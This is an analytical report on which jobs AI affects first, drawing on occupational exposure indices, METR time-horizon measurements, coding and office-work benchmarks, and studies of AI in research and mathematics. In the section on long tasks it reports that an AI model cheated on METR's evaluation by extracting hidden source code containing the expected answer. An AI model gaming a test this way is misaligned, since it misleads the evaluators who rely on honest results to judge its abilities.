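Interpreters and translators have the highest score, at 0.49, followed by historians, writers and sales representatives for services. People who program computer-controlled machine tools are fifth, customer service representatives seventh and mathematicians tenth. Data scientists are 19th and web developers 21st. Software developers and computer programmers are not in the top 40.

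Scores for the broader occupational groups are closer together. Computer and mathematical occupations and sales occupations both score highest at 0.29, followed by office and administrative work at 0.26. Life, physical and social science occupations score 0.19. Within research, mathematical science occupations score 0.32, social scientists 0.26, and physical and life scientists about 0.2.

Programmers might rank lower here than in Anthropic's results because Copilot was a free, general-purpose chatbot and the data predate the spread of coding agents. The method also counts every activity above the 0.05% threshold equally, whether it makes up 0.1% of use or 10%. This prevents one popular use from dominating the score, but it also discards evidence that people find AI especially useful for coding.

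These scores correlate at 0.73 with the share of tasks that Eloundou and colleagues' raters thought a chatbot alone could speed up enough to count as exposed. The Microsoft researchers concluded that the earlier ratings had underestimated AI's relevance to software developers and proofreaders. Another AI model judged whether Copilot had completed each task, so a high score for historians does not show that AI can write good history. The data also don't measure how much time users saved.

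### The narrow gap between software and clerical work

Results from the different measures vary most for mathematics and science:

| Measure | Software | Customer service and clerical work | Mathematics and science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, human β ratings | None in the top five | None in the top five | Survey researchers 84%, animal scientists 78% |
| Anthropic, observed exposure | Programmers 75% | Customer service 70%, data entry 67% | None in the top ten |
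| *Working with AI*, applicability | Web developers 0.35 | Customer service 0.41 | Mathematicians 0.39, life scientists 0.20 |

Programmers score only five points higher than customer service representatives in Anthropic's results, and the underlying ratings are too uncertain for that gap to show which occupation will be automated first. Microsoft's data rank customer service above software. The measures support the claim that AI can do more for people who work with information than for people who do physical work, but programmers are only one group of information workers.

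The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combine several outside measures to sort occupations into four levels. According to TechInformed, three of the measures are theoretical and two are based on Claude and Copilot use. The highest level contains 206 occupations, including both web developers and customer service representatives.

Combining measures reduces the effect of a mistake in any one of them, but it can't remove mistakes they share. Observed exposure is calculated partly from the β ratings, so the two will tend to agree even if the ratings are wrong. Copilot's records are better independent evidence because the researchers calculated their scores without using the earlier ratings.

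### What a coding-heavy product does to the ranking

Programmers are so over-represented among Claude's customers that almost any common programming task will appear in Claude's records often enough to count as covered, while a task that legal assistants do mainly with another company's chatbot might not. If programmers rank first in observed exposure, that is partly because of who uses Claude, so the ranking doesn't independently confirm that coding leads in AI use.

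In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) rebuilt a version of Anthropic's exposure score in which each occupation's share of AI conversations affects its exposure. Statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries were among the most exposed. When they replaced each occupation's share of conversations with its share of US employment, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers ranked highest instead.

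This second ranking is also flawed, because it favours large occupations. Suppose AI could do half the tasks in each of two jobs. The first job has 1% of workers and 10% of Claude conversations, and the second has 10% of workers and 1% of conversations. Workers in both jobs are equally exposed, but weighting by conversations puts the first job far ahead, and weighting by employment puts the second far ahead. Yin and Ogut acknowledge that when a measure is based only on usage shares, their correction leaves only employment shares. The new ranking is therefore better evidence of where most of the exposed workers are than of which job AI can do most of.

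Yin and Ogut's rebuilt score also differs from the one Anthropic published. Changing the weights moved customer service representatives up 145 places in the rebuilt ranking, but they were already second in Anthropic's. Anthropic's ranking is probably less sensitive to the volume of use, because a task doesn't become more covered once its use passes Anthropic's threshold.

Rankings based on Claude usage change with its customers and products. Yin and Ogut compared Anthropic's data releases from December 2024 to February 2026 and found that 42% of occupations had moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Some of that movement could reflect better models. But Anthropic also launched Claude Code and changed its prices over the same period, which could shift the ranking even if what AI can do for an occupation stayed the same.

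Another reason for caution is that measures based on an AI product do not closely match the AI use that workers report. Yin and Ogut compared such measures with the Real-Time Population Survey, a national survey of US adults, and found no rank correlation above 0.41. Errors in matching conversations to tasks may explain some of the difference. More than 15% of OpenAI chats were matched to the task of editing written materials or documents, although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations whose task lists include it. AI use was spread over many more tasks in the survey than in chat records.

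Customer service ranks near the top in both Anthropic's and Microsoft's results, even though their products have different users. Programmers rank first only in the Claude data, so their top rank is less well established than customer service's high exposure.

### What workers say about their own jobs

In the spring 2026 survey described earlier, Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own now and in 12 months. They chose from five bands ranging from almost none to nearly all. Nearly six in ten picked a higher band for 12 months ahead, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

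People in occupations with higher theoretical or observed exposure also reported that AI could do more of their work now, but they expected about the same further gain over the year as people in less exposed occupations. In Anthropic's example, a software engineer and a construction manager expect about the same increase.

Equal gains in the share of tasks AI can do would leave the ranking of occupations by exposure unchanged. For example, if AI can do 60% of an engineer's tasks and 20% of a manager's, and both figures rise by ten percentage points a year, the gap stays at 40 points and the manager reaches the engineer's present level in four years. This pattern would be more consistent with the steady improvement across many tasks that Mertens and colleagues found than with a surge confined to software.

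But the survey is weak evidence that this will happen. A construction manager who uses Claude regularly may have a more computer-based job than other construction managers, or more faith in AI. Respondents may also have based their expectations on general news about AI rather than experience of their own work. Those who had already chosen the top band could not pick a higher one, so the survey may understate the gain that people in the most exposed jobs expect.

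People with at least 15 years of work experience put the share of tasks that AI could do about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year. Experienced staff may do different tasks under the same job title, or they may see difficulties that newcomers miss. O*NET's task lists poorly capture the judgement that many respondents said AI lacks.

### How earlier estimates fared

Older indices often ranked different workers as most exposed. For their 2017 estimates, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had experts label the occupations they felt confident about, then used a statistical model to extend those labels to other occupations. Eloundou and colleagues found that a higher Frey–Osborne score went with slightly lower LLM exposure after accounting for other indices.

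*Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), from the International Labour Organization, reports that earlier measures of computerisation suggested lower-paid workers in repetitive jobs were most at risk, whereas newer AI measures point to analytical, administrative and managerial work. The earlier measures may have been right about the technology they covered, but anyone using them to predict which work language models would affect first would have looked mainly at the wrong jobs.

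Today's scores can go out of date in the same way. Cohere (2026), a company that makes language models, describes how the 2023 ratings spread into policy analysis although they apply to particular AI systems at one moment. Ratings made before coding agents existed could not account for AI systems that run a program, find the error and try again. If such systems improved software work more than clerical work, the old ratings would understate software's lead.

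Estimates can also be right about what is possible and still be poor predictors of what happens to jobs. Anthropic cites a prominent attempt to identify US jobs that employers could move abroad, which classed about a quarter of jobs as vulnerable. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. The US government's forecasts for occupations got the direction of change right, but they were little better than simply extending past trends.

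## Tests of AI on software tasks and on other work

Exposure ratings depend on someone's judgement of what AI could do. Tests measure this more directly, by giving AI systems a task and checking the result. They show that AI has become very good at software tasks. The strongest models can complete some that would take a skilled person about a week, and the length of the tasks they can complete has been doubling every few months. There is weaker evidence that software is ahead of all other work. AI does at least as well at mathematics, and a 2025 comparison found that it was improving about as fast at several other kinds of computer work as at software.

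### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. Most of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the AI, and times them. In the original study, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the professionals earned extra pay for speed or success. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer needs 30 minutes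 and another needs two hours, the task counts as one hour. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for errors.

An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results to predict the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The chance is close to 100% for very short tasks and close to zero for very long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

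Suppose an agent's curve gives it an 80% chance of success on one-hour tasks, or odds of 4 to 1. With task length on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of length multiplies the odds by the same factor. If that factor is one half, the odds are 2 to 1 at two hours (a 67% chance) and even at four hours (50%). The chance falls to 33% at eight hours and 20% at 16 hours. This agent's 50% time horizon is four hours, and its 80% time horizon is one hour.

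The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and solved the rest on some attempts but not others.

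METR times people who, like new hires or freelancers, have never seen the project before. Someone who knows the code well might do a "four-hour" task much faster. METR therefore warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### How fast the horizon has grown

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds. By early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 50 minutes, and METR calculated that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months.

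In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and tested 14 models again. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed the same, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the models released before 2023. The doubling times for more recent periods became shorter:

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite | Growth per year at the revised rate |
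|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The choice of tasks caused most of this change. The estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5, which steepened the trend between them. METR's range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, so the evidence supports fast growth much more strongly than it supports any exact rate.

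Two reanalyses of the data reach a similar conclusion. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats uncertain human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain. An error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would hardly affect the trend because it would shift every model's horizon together. The trend could be wrong if METR timed stronger engineers on the harder tasks. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than estimated.

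*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models made the easier increase between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in time horizons after 2023 required relatively little improvement in the models. This can't explain the growth since early 2025.

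METR's newest measurements come from a November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses a new suite with much longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is between the January estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. As a rough check, growth from one hour in February 2025 to 40 hours in September 2026 is 5.3 doublings in 19 months, or one every 3.6 months.

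Progress in 2026 was faster than at least one well-informed forecaster expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and the best models reached roughly 40 by autumn.

### Why long tasks are too few

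The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. Only five tasks in the suite were 16 hours or longer, according to *METR Benchmarking*.

When a model solves nearly every task in the suite, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time is near or beyond the longest tasks, where there are few data points to fit a curve to. With only five such tasks, solving three rather than two raises the success rate from 40% to 60%. Opus 4.6 already had this problem, and Cotra reports that its 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

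Small choices in the analysis also matter more in this range. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less.

How cheating is scored can change the results even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. *METR Benchmarking* reports a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

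The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing three attempts at a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, and some of those attempts will fail. METR's November suite therefore relies mostly on estimated human times, so the figure of "about a working week" could easily be off by a factor of two. At the current pace, though, an error of that size amounts to less than four months of progress.

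### Software benchmarks and usable code

The leading models also score close together on other software benchmarks. On the Coding Agent Index in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 led with 70 and GPT-6 Astra scored 67. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index of AI capability and also publishes a version for software engineering. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164 on the software version.

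GPT-6 Astra scored two points more than its predecessor on the Coding Agent Index but used about a third as many tokens. It also cost less than half as much per task as Claude Fable 5, which had the same score. Automation can therefore spread even when benchmark scores barely rise, because a cheaper agent can take on jobs that were not worth giving to AI before.

These benchmarks mostly check whether code works, but maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, may still reject working code. SWE-bench, one of the best known, takes real problems from open-source projects and uses automatic tests to check whether an AI's change fixes them. METR asked maintainers to review changes that had passed these tests. The maintainers rejected about half, for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study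 Shows* (2026).

If an agent passes the tests on 80% of problems and maintainers would accept half of those changes, only 40% of its work is ready to use as submitted. The real gap between passing tests and producing usable work is probably smaller, because maintainers also send back changes written by people, and an agent could often fix the problem once someone had pointed it out. METR published the finding in March 2026, so it is weak evidence about models released since.

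Companies' tests of AI on their own work show a similar gap. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the models complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's trained models.

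Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure this gap. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimates the horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam lacked METR measurements for these comparisons and instead converted scores on Epoch AI's general index into horizons, which adds error. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees set may be impossible.

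A gap of that size would still be large after generous corrections, which is a strong reason not to equate a week-long horizon with a week of a programmer's job. It doesn't show that software has lost its lead, because tests of other work are also tidier than the jobs they represent. If the real figures are much lower for every occupation, the ranking of occupations may be the same.

### Software and other work on one scale

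Most tests of different kinds of work have no common unit, so a score of 70% on a coding test and 50% on a legal test may mean only that the coding test is easier. Time horizons avoid part of this problem because they measure both kinds of task by how long people need to complete them.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to existing tests in areas including mathematics, science questions, programming, computer use, video understanding and self-driving. Software, mathematics and scientific question-answering had the longest horizons, from about 50 minutes to more than three hours. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, where an AI operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking. If the software horizon were 100 minutes, the visual computer use horizon would be one to two and a half minutes.

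The rates of improvement were much closer together. Horizons in the leading group were doubling every two to six months, and those in computer use were growing at similar rates. Horizons in self-driving grew much more slowly, doubling about 0.6 times a year. In mid-2025, horizons in software were far longer than in computer use and about as long as in mathematics, but they were not clearly growing faster than in either.

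If the time horizon for computer use started 64 times shorter than the one for software, and both doubled every four months, computer use would reach software's starting level after six doublings, or two years. Software's horizon would also have grown 64-fold by then, so computer use would still be 64 times behind. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

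Most of those tests were collections of short questions or exercises, and METR had to estimate many of the human completion times. The comparison is also more than a year old, which is a long time given how fast AI is improving. It is still better evidence of which work is being automated first than the software trend alone, because a trend for one kind of work can't show whether that work is ahead of others.

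Later evidence suggests that AI may have begun improving faster in programming and mathematics than in other fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in those two fields. It found no acceleration on another measure, WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, but it had little data from before the change. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. AI companies have also explicitly targeted programming and mathematics, because models learn more easily from work that a computer can check.

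Mathematics is the clearest reason not to single out software as the work AI does best. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. It also set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, while its software score was 164. The two scores come from different sets of problems, so the six-point difference means little by itself, but it gives no sign that AI is worse at mathematics. However, the United States has so few mathematicians that a lead in mathematics hardly shows up in figures on employment or AI use.

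### Tests of office work

Computer use matters for most office jobs because it is the only practical way for an AI to operate many workplace programs. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. The two models differed by two points on the Coding Agent Index, so the visible improvement between them was greater in computer use. Points on different tests are only loosely comparable, but computer use is clearly improving along with software work.

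OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) comes closest to directly testing AI on white-collar work. It covers 44 occupations, including software developers, nurses and lawyers. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or building a financial spreadsheet. Other professionals then compared an AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

When OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work was at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra to compare with that model's coding results (EconoTimes, 2026).

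A rise from 48% to 83% in about six months strongly suggests that AI was improving quickly at more than software work. GDPval is much less useful for ranking occupations. Its public set has 220 tasks, five for each occupation, so the result on one task can move an occupation's score by up to 20 percentage points. Five tasks are too few to tell reliably whether AI is better at a software developer's work than at an accountant's.

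The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, found much weaker AI performance than GDPval had a month earlier. It tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as video production, architecture and product design. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version, and the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects.

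In the autumn of 2025, AI matched professionals on nearly half of the GDPval tasks but failed almost all of the freelance projects. GDPval gave the AI a clear brief and asked for a file such as a document or spreadsheet. The freelance projects were longer and often needed animation, drawings or three-dimensional models, and one serious fault could make the whole project fail. The 2.5% score on those projects is for agents from more than a year ago and should not be taken as current. The contrast between the two tests matters more here, because software can be far ahead of design projects but only slightly ahead of routine written work, if at all.

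An AI's tools also affect these comparisons. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the test organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% in another, according to EconoTimes. Programmers have had specialised agents, such as Codex and Claude Code, for longer than most other professions have had comparable tools. Part of software's lead may therefore be due to its tools, and other occupations could close that part of the gap without any improvement in the underlying models.

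### Physical work

General-purpose models can now control robots to some extent. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), from the firm behind the Coding Agent Index, tested language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), published the same month, reports that a real humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

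The factory result is higher because the robot did one kind of job in a known setting with models built for robots. It was a proof of concept, and one failure in every 25 attempts may be too many for a production line. Neither test compares the robot's work with human time, so the results can't be measured against a software horizon of a working week. The robots' tasks are much simpler, though, since a person can pack a part in moments, while a week-long software task involves thousands of connected decisions. AI is clearly less capable at physical work than at software, but the two results are too recent to show much about how fast it is improving at physical work.

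### Which work gets tested

Researchers have tested AI far more on software than on other work, mainly because software tasks are easier to test. A researcher can take an old bug, run an AI's fix through automatic checks and repeat this thousands of times at low cost. Grading a lesson plan or a negotiation requires experts, who cost money and disagree with one another. METR chose most of its original tasks because they were self-contained and a computer could score them.

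This selection could make software look further ahead than it is. If AI had improved as quickly at planning lessons, no long series of measurements would show it. New software tests also appear soon after old ones become too easy, which keeps progress visible. In a field with one test every two years, the same progress would look like a single jump, or go unnoticed if nobody repeated the test.

Naam argues that even in computer science, automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks over the messiness of real work. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the whole of the work. The parts of programming that are hardest to mark, such as deciding what to build, barely appear in the trend. AI may therefore look better at software than at other work partly because software tests leave out more of what makes a job difficult.

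METR tried to correct for this in its November report by including tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR doesn't yet have enough tasks of this kind to estimate how fast models are improving at them.

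Studies that choose tasks regardless of how easily a computer can mark them are a partial answer. Mertens and colleagues relied on workers' judgement instead of automatic marking and found steady improvement across many tasks. They covered only tasks that can be done in text, which leaves out physical jobs and much of the coordination in office jobs. Within that range, their results suggest that AI appears to be improving faster at software than at other desk work partly because researchers have measured software much more often.

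## Tests and usage records for research work

Whether research is being automated early, as software is, depends heavily on the field and the task. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI now finds the central idea of some papers. In AI research, it does well at experiments that someone else has specified. In most other sciences, researchers use it mainly for reading, writing and data analysis, and much less for collecting data. Much of the apparent evidence about research concerns the programming that researchers do.

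### The steps of a research project

A research project has roughly seven steps, though researchers often go back to earlier ones. The same step can mean very different work in different fields:

| Step | AI research | Mathematics | Laboratory biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Which training method to try | Which conjecture to attack | Which gene to study |
| Reading | Papers and other people's code | Papers | Papers and databases |
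| Designing | Planning a fair comparison | Outlining a proof | Planning the experiment and its controls |
| Running | Training models | Working out the argument | Growing and treating cells |
| Analysing | Comparing scores | Finding what the proof implies | Measuring and doing statistics |
| Judging | Deciding whether a gain is real | Checking every step | Ruling out other explanations |
| Writing | Paper or internal report | Paper | Paper |

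Evidence about one step of research is of little use for judging the others. A model that analyses data well may be poor at choosing questions, and a test that supplies the question doesn't measure that skill. Some steps also depend on more than ability. Cells, for example, take just as long to grow when an AI has designed the experiment.

### AI research

RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR published in 2024, was one of the first tests to compare AI agents directly with experts on AI research. It has seven open-ended problems. In one, the participant speeds up a training program without changing its result. In another, the participant uses small experiments to predict the best settings for a training run too large to try. Each problem comes with a working but weak solution, which scores 0, and METR's own strong solution scores 1. METR had 61 experts make 71 attempts of eight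 hours each, and 24% of these matched or beat the strong solution.

METR compared agents with human experts using the same total time, which either could divide among several attempts, with only the best one counted. An agent with eight hours could make one long attempt or sixteen half-hour ones. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts but gained less from extra time.

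The RE-Bench results are out of date, because agents can now finish software and research-engineering tasks that take a person about a working week. The test's design still matters, because many later tests share it. RE-Bench covers designing, running and analysing experiments. METR chose the questions and wrote the scoring rules, so the test leaves out choosing a question and most of the work of judging results.

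OpenAI's November 2026 tests on its own employees' tasks, described earlier, are closer to actual work. Its models succeeded more often on research tasks of two to four hours than on complex coding tasks. But the two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty for reasons other than the kind of work, so the results can't show whether AI is better at research or coding.

AI does worse on the steps that RE-Bench leaves out. METR found this when models designed tests for its researchers, and Anthropic reports that Claude is weaker at choosing goals.

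AI researchers are also unusually heavy users of coding agents. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions from August and September. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a summary of the study for Korean developers, reports that specialists in AI and machine learning are 1.2% of the world's researchers. Their subject accounted for 5.0% of research sessions in the Claude chatbot and Cowork, and for 15.2% of those in Claude Code. The Claude Code figure is nearly 13 times their share of researchers.

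Some of those sessions probably came from software engineers, since an engineer who adapts a model for a product does much the same work as a researcher. The study also covers only individuals' accounts, so it is little help in understanding the few companies where most of the leading AI research happens.

### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written on 372 open problems, mostly in mathematics. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions number about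 234, or 6% of the problems attempted.

The 6% score was on problems that no mathematician had solved, so it is not comparable to an examination score. Leech and colleagues judged at least three of the results to be at the level of the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching through many cases. Most of the others were general proofs.

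People did little of the work between stating a problem and receiving a proof. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's strongest consumer service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. But mathematicians had posed the problems, often decades earlier, and OpenAI decided which ones to give the model. The company has promised better citations and clearer exposition in later releases, so the writing was evidently weaker than the proofs.

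Judging was partly automatic because about 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Another 14 manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research of this kind.

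In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network using links with the lowest total weight. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades. The researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", according to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). They had verified, simplified and clarified what GPT-6.2 Astra produced.

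Other papers from the same month describe a similar division of work in more detail. *Polynomial Lower Bounds for Steiner Shortcuts via Test Functions* (2026) refutes a conjecture about shortcuts in networks. GPT-6 Astra found the refutation with very little interaction, but its proof was complicated and contained no clear general technique. The authors simplified the proof over many rounds until they had a method others could reuse. They then gave the method to the model, which used it to find a stronger result. In *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 found the first version of an algorithm and a proof that the problem is hard, and the authors simplified both and wrote the paper.

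The author and GPT-6 Astra contributed more equally in *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026). The author gave the model a proof for one special kind of network, and the model extended it to all networks. One step of the model's argument reminded the author of an existing framework, and the author suggested combining the two. The model then found the argument that gave the final, much better bound. Without the author's suggestion, the model might have stopped at the weaker bound.

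*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) relied on Claude for more of the project. Claude proposed ideas, worked out proofs, wrote the code for experiments and drafted the text. The author started from their own 2020 results, directed the research, added ideas and checked the proofs.

These examples can't show how often AI supplies the main idea of a paper. Some researchers still use AI in a more limited way. For *On the Communication Complexity of Shortcut Set Computation* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed arguments, corrected small parts of proofs and edited the text, but the authors developed the main ideas without it. People had a large part in judging the results in all five papers, and did most of the writing in most of them. People also largely chose the questions, although the model that turned a special case into a general theorem arguably chose a better question.

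### Why a proof differs from an experiment

Mathematics suits AI because failed attempts take little time and a computer can confirm a success. At OpenAI's rate of 6%, the model needs about 17 attempts for each full solution. If each attempt takes three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, the total is 51 hours, and the attempts can run at the same time. If AI gives a biologist 17 hypotheses, one of which is right, a technician might need two weeks to test each. Testing them all would then take 34 weeks, however quickly the AI produced them.

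Even a proof in Lean needs some human judgement, because someone has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. This is often far less work than checking the proof. One of OpenAI's manuscripts, a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis on the spacing of prime numbers, is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes up nine lines. A proof of the full hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. Biologists can't check their results this way. If a drug shrinks tumours in mice, they still have to ask whether the dose was realistic and the mice were typical.

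AI research is somewhere in between. A computer can run the experiments and score the results, but a large training run takes a long time and many expensive chips. A higher score may also come from chance or a flaw in the test, so it doesn't prove the new method is better.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of scientists with data from 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Respondents estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But nearly half of the 637 researchers surveyed reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). They also spent substantial time checking AI output.

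The same study gives the most direct evidence that scientists are ahead of other workers in using AI. Scientific occupations make up a larger share of Gemini use than of employment, and nearly half of the surveyed scientists use some form of AI every day. People who agree to answer a survey about AI may be keener on it than their colleagues, but the Gemini records aren't affected by who agrees to a survey.

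### What scientists use Claude for

Anthropic's study gives the most detailed picture of use within research. It covers 128,914 sessions in the Claude chatbot and Cowork and 78,135 in Claude Code. A classifier first decided whether a session was scientific research, then matched it to one of 7,262 research tasks from a database called SciNet. Anthropic compared the results with SciNet's estimates of how researchers divide their research time:

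| Kind of work | Share of research time | Claude chatbot and Cowork | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

In the chatbot and Cowork, data analysis made up only a slightly larger share of sessions than of researchers' time, while writing's share of sessions was twice its share of their time. The gap for analysis was much larger in Claude Code, as expected for a programming tool. In both products, data gathering made up a far smaller share of sessions than of researchers' time.

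The matching is rough. In a test on 5,000 artificial transcripts, the classifier chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time, according to Park. But the broad pattern barely changed when Anthropic kept only the sessions with the highest classifier confidence. The estimates of researchers' time are also weak, because a language model helped to build SciNet. Errors in those estimates probably don't explain a gap as large as the one for data gathering, but they might explain the six-point excess for analysis in the chatbot.

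Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, who ranked ideas and hypotheses as most important to their results and data gathering second, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Researchers therefore used Claude least, relative to the time they spend, for the two activities these scientists considered most important. The scientists were mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences, where experiments are expensive, and mathematicians would be unlikely to rank data gathering second.

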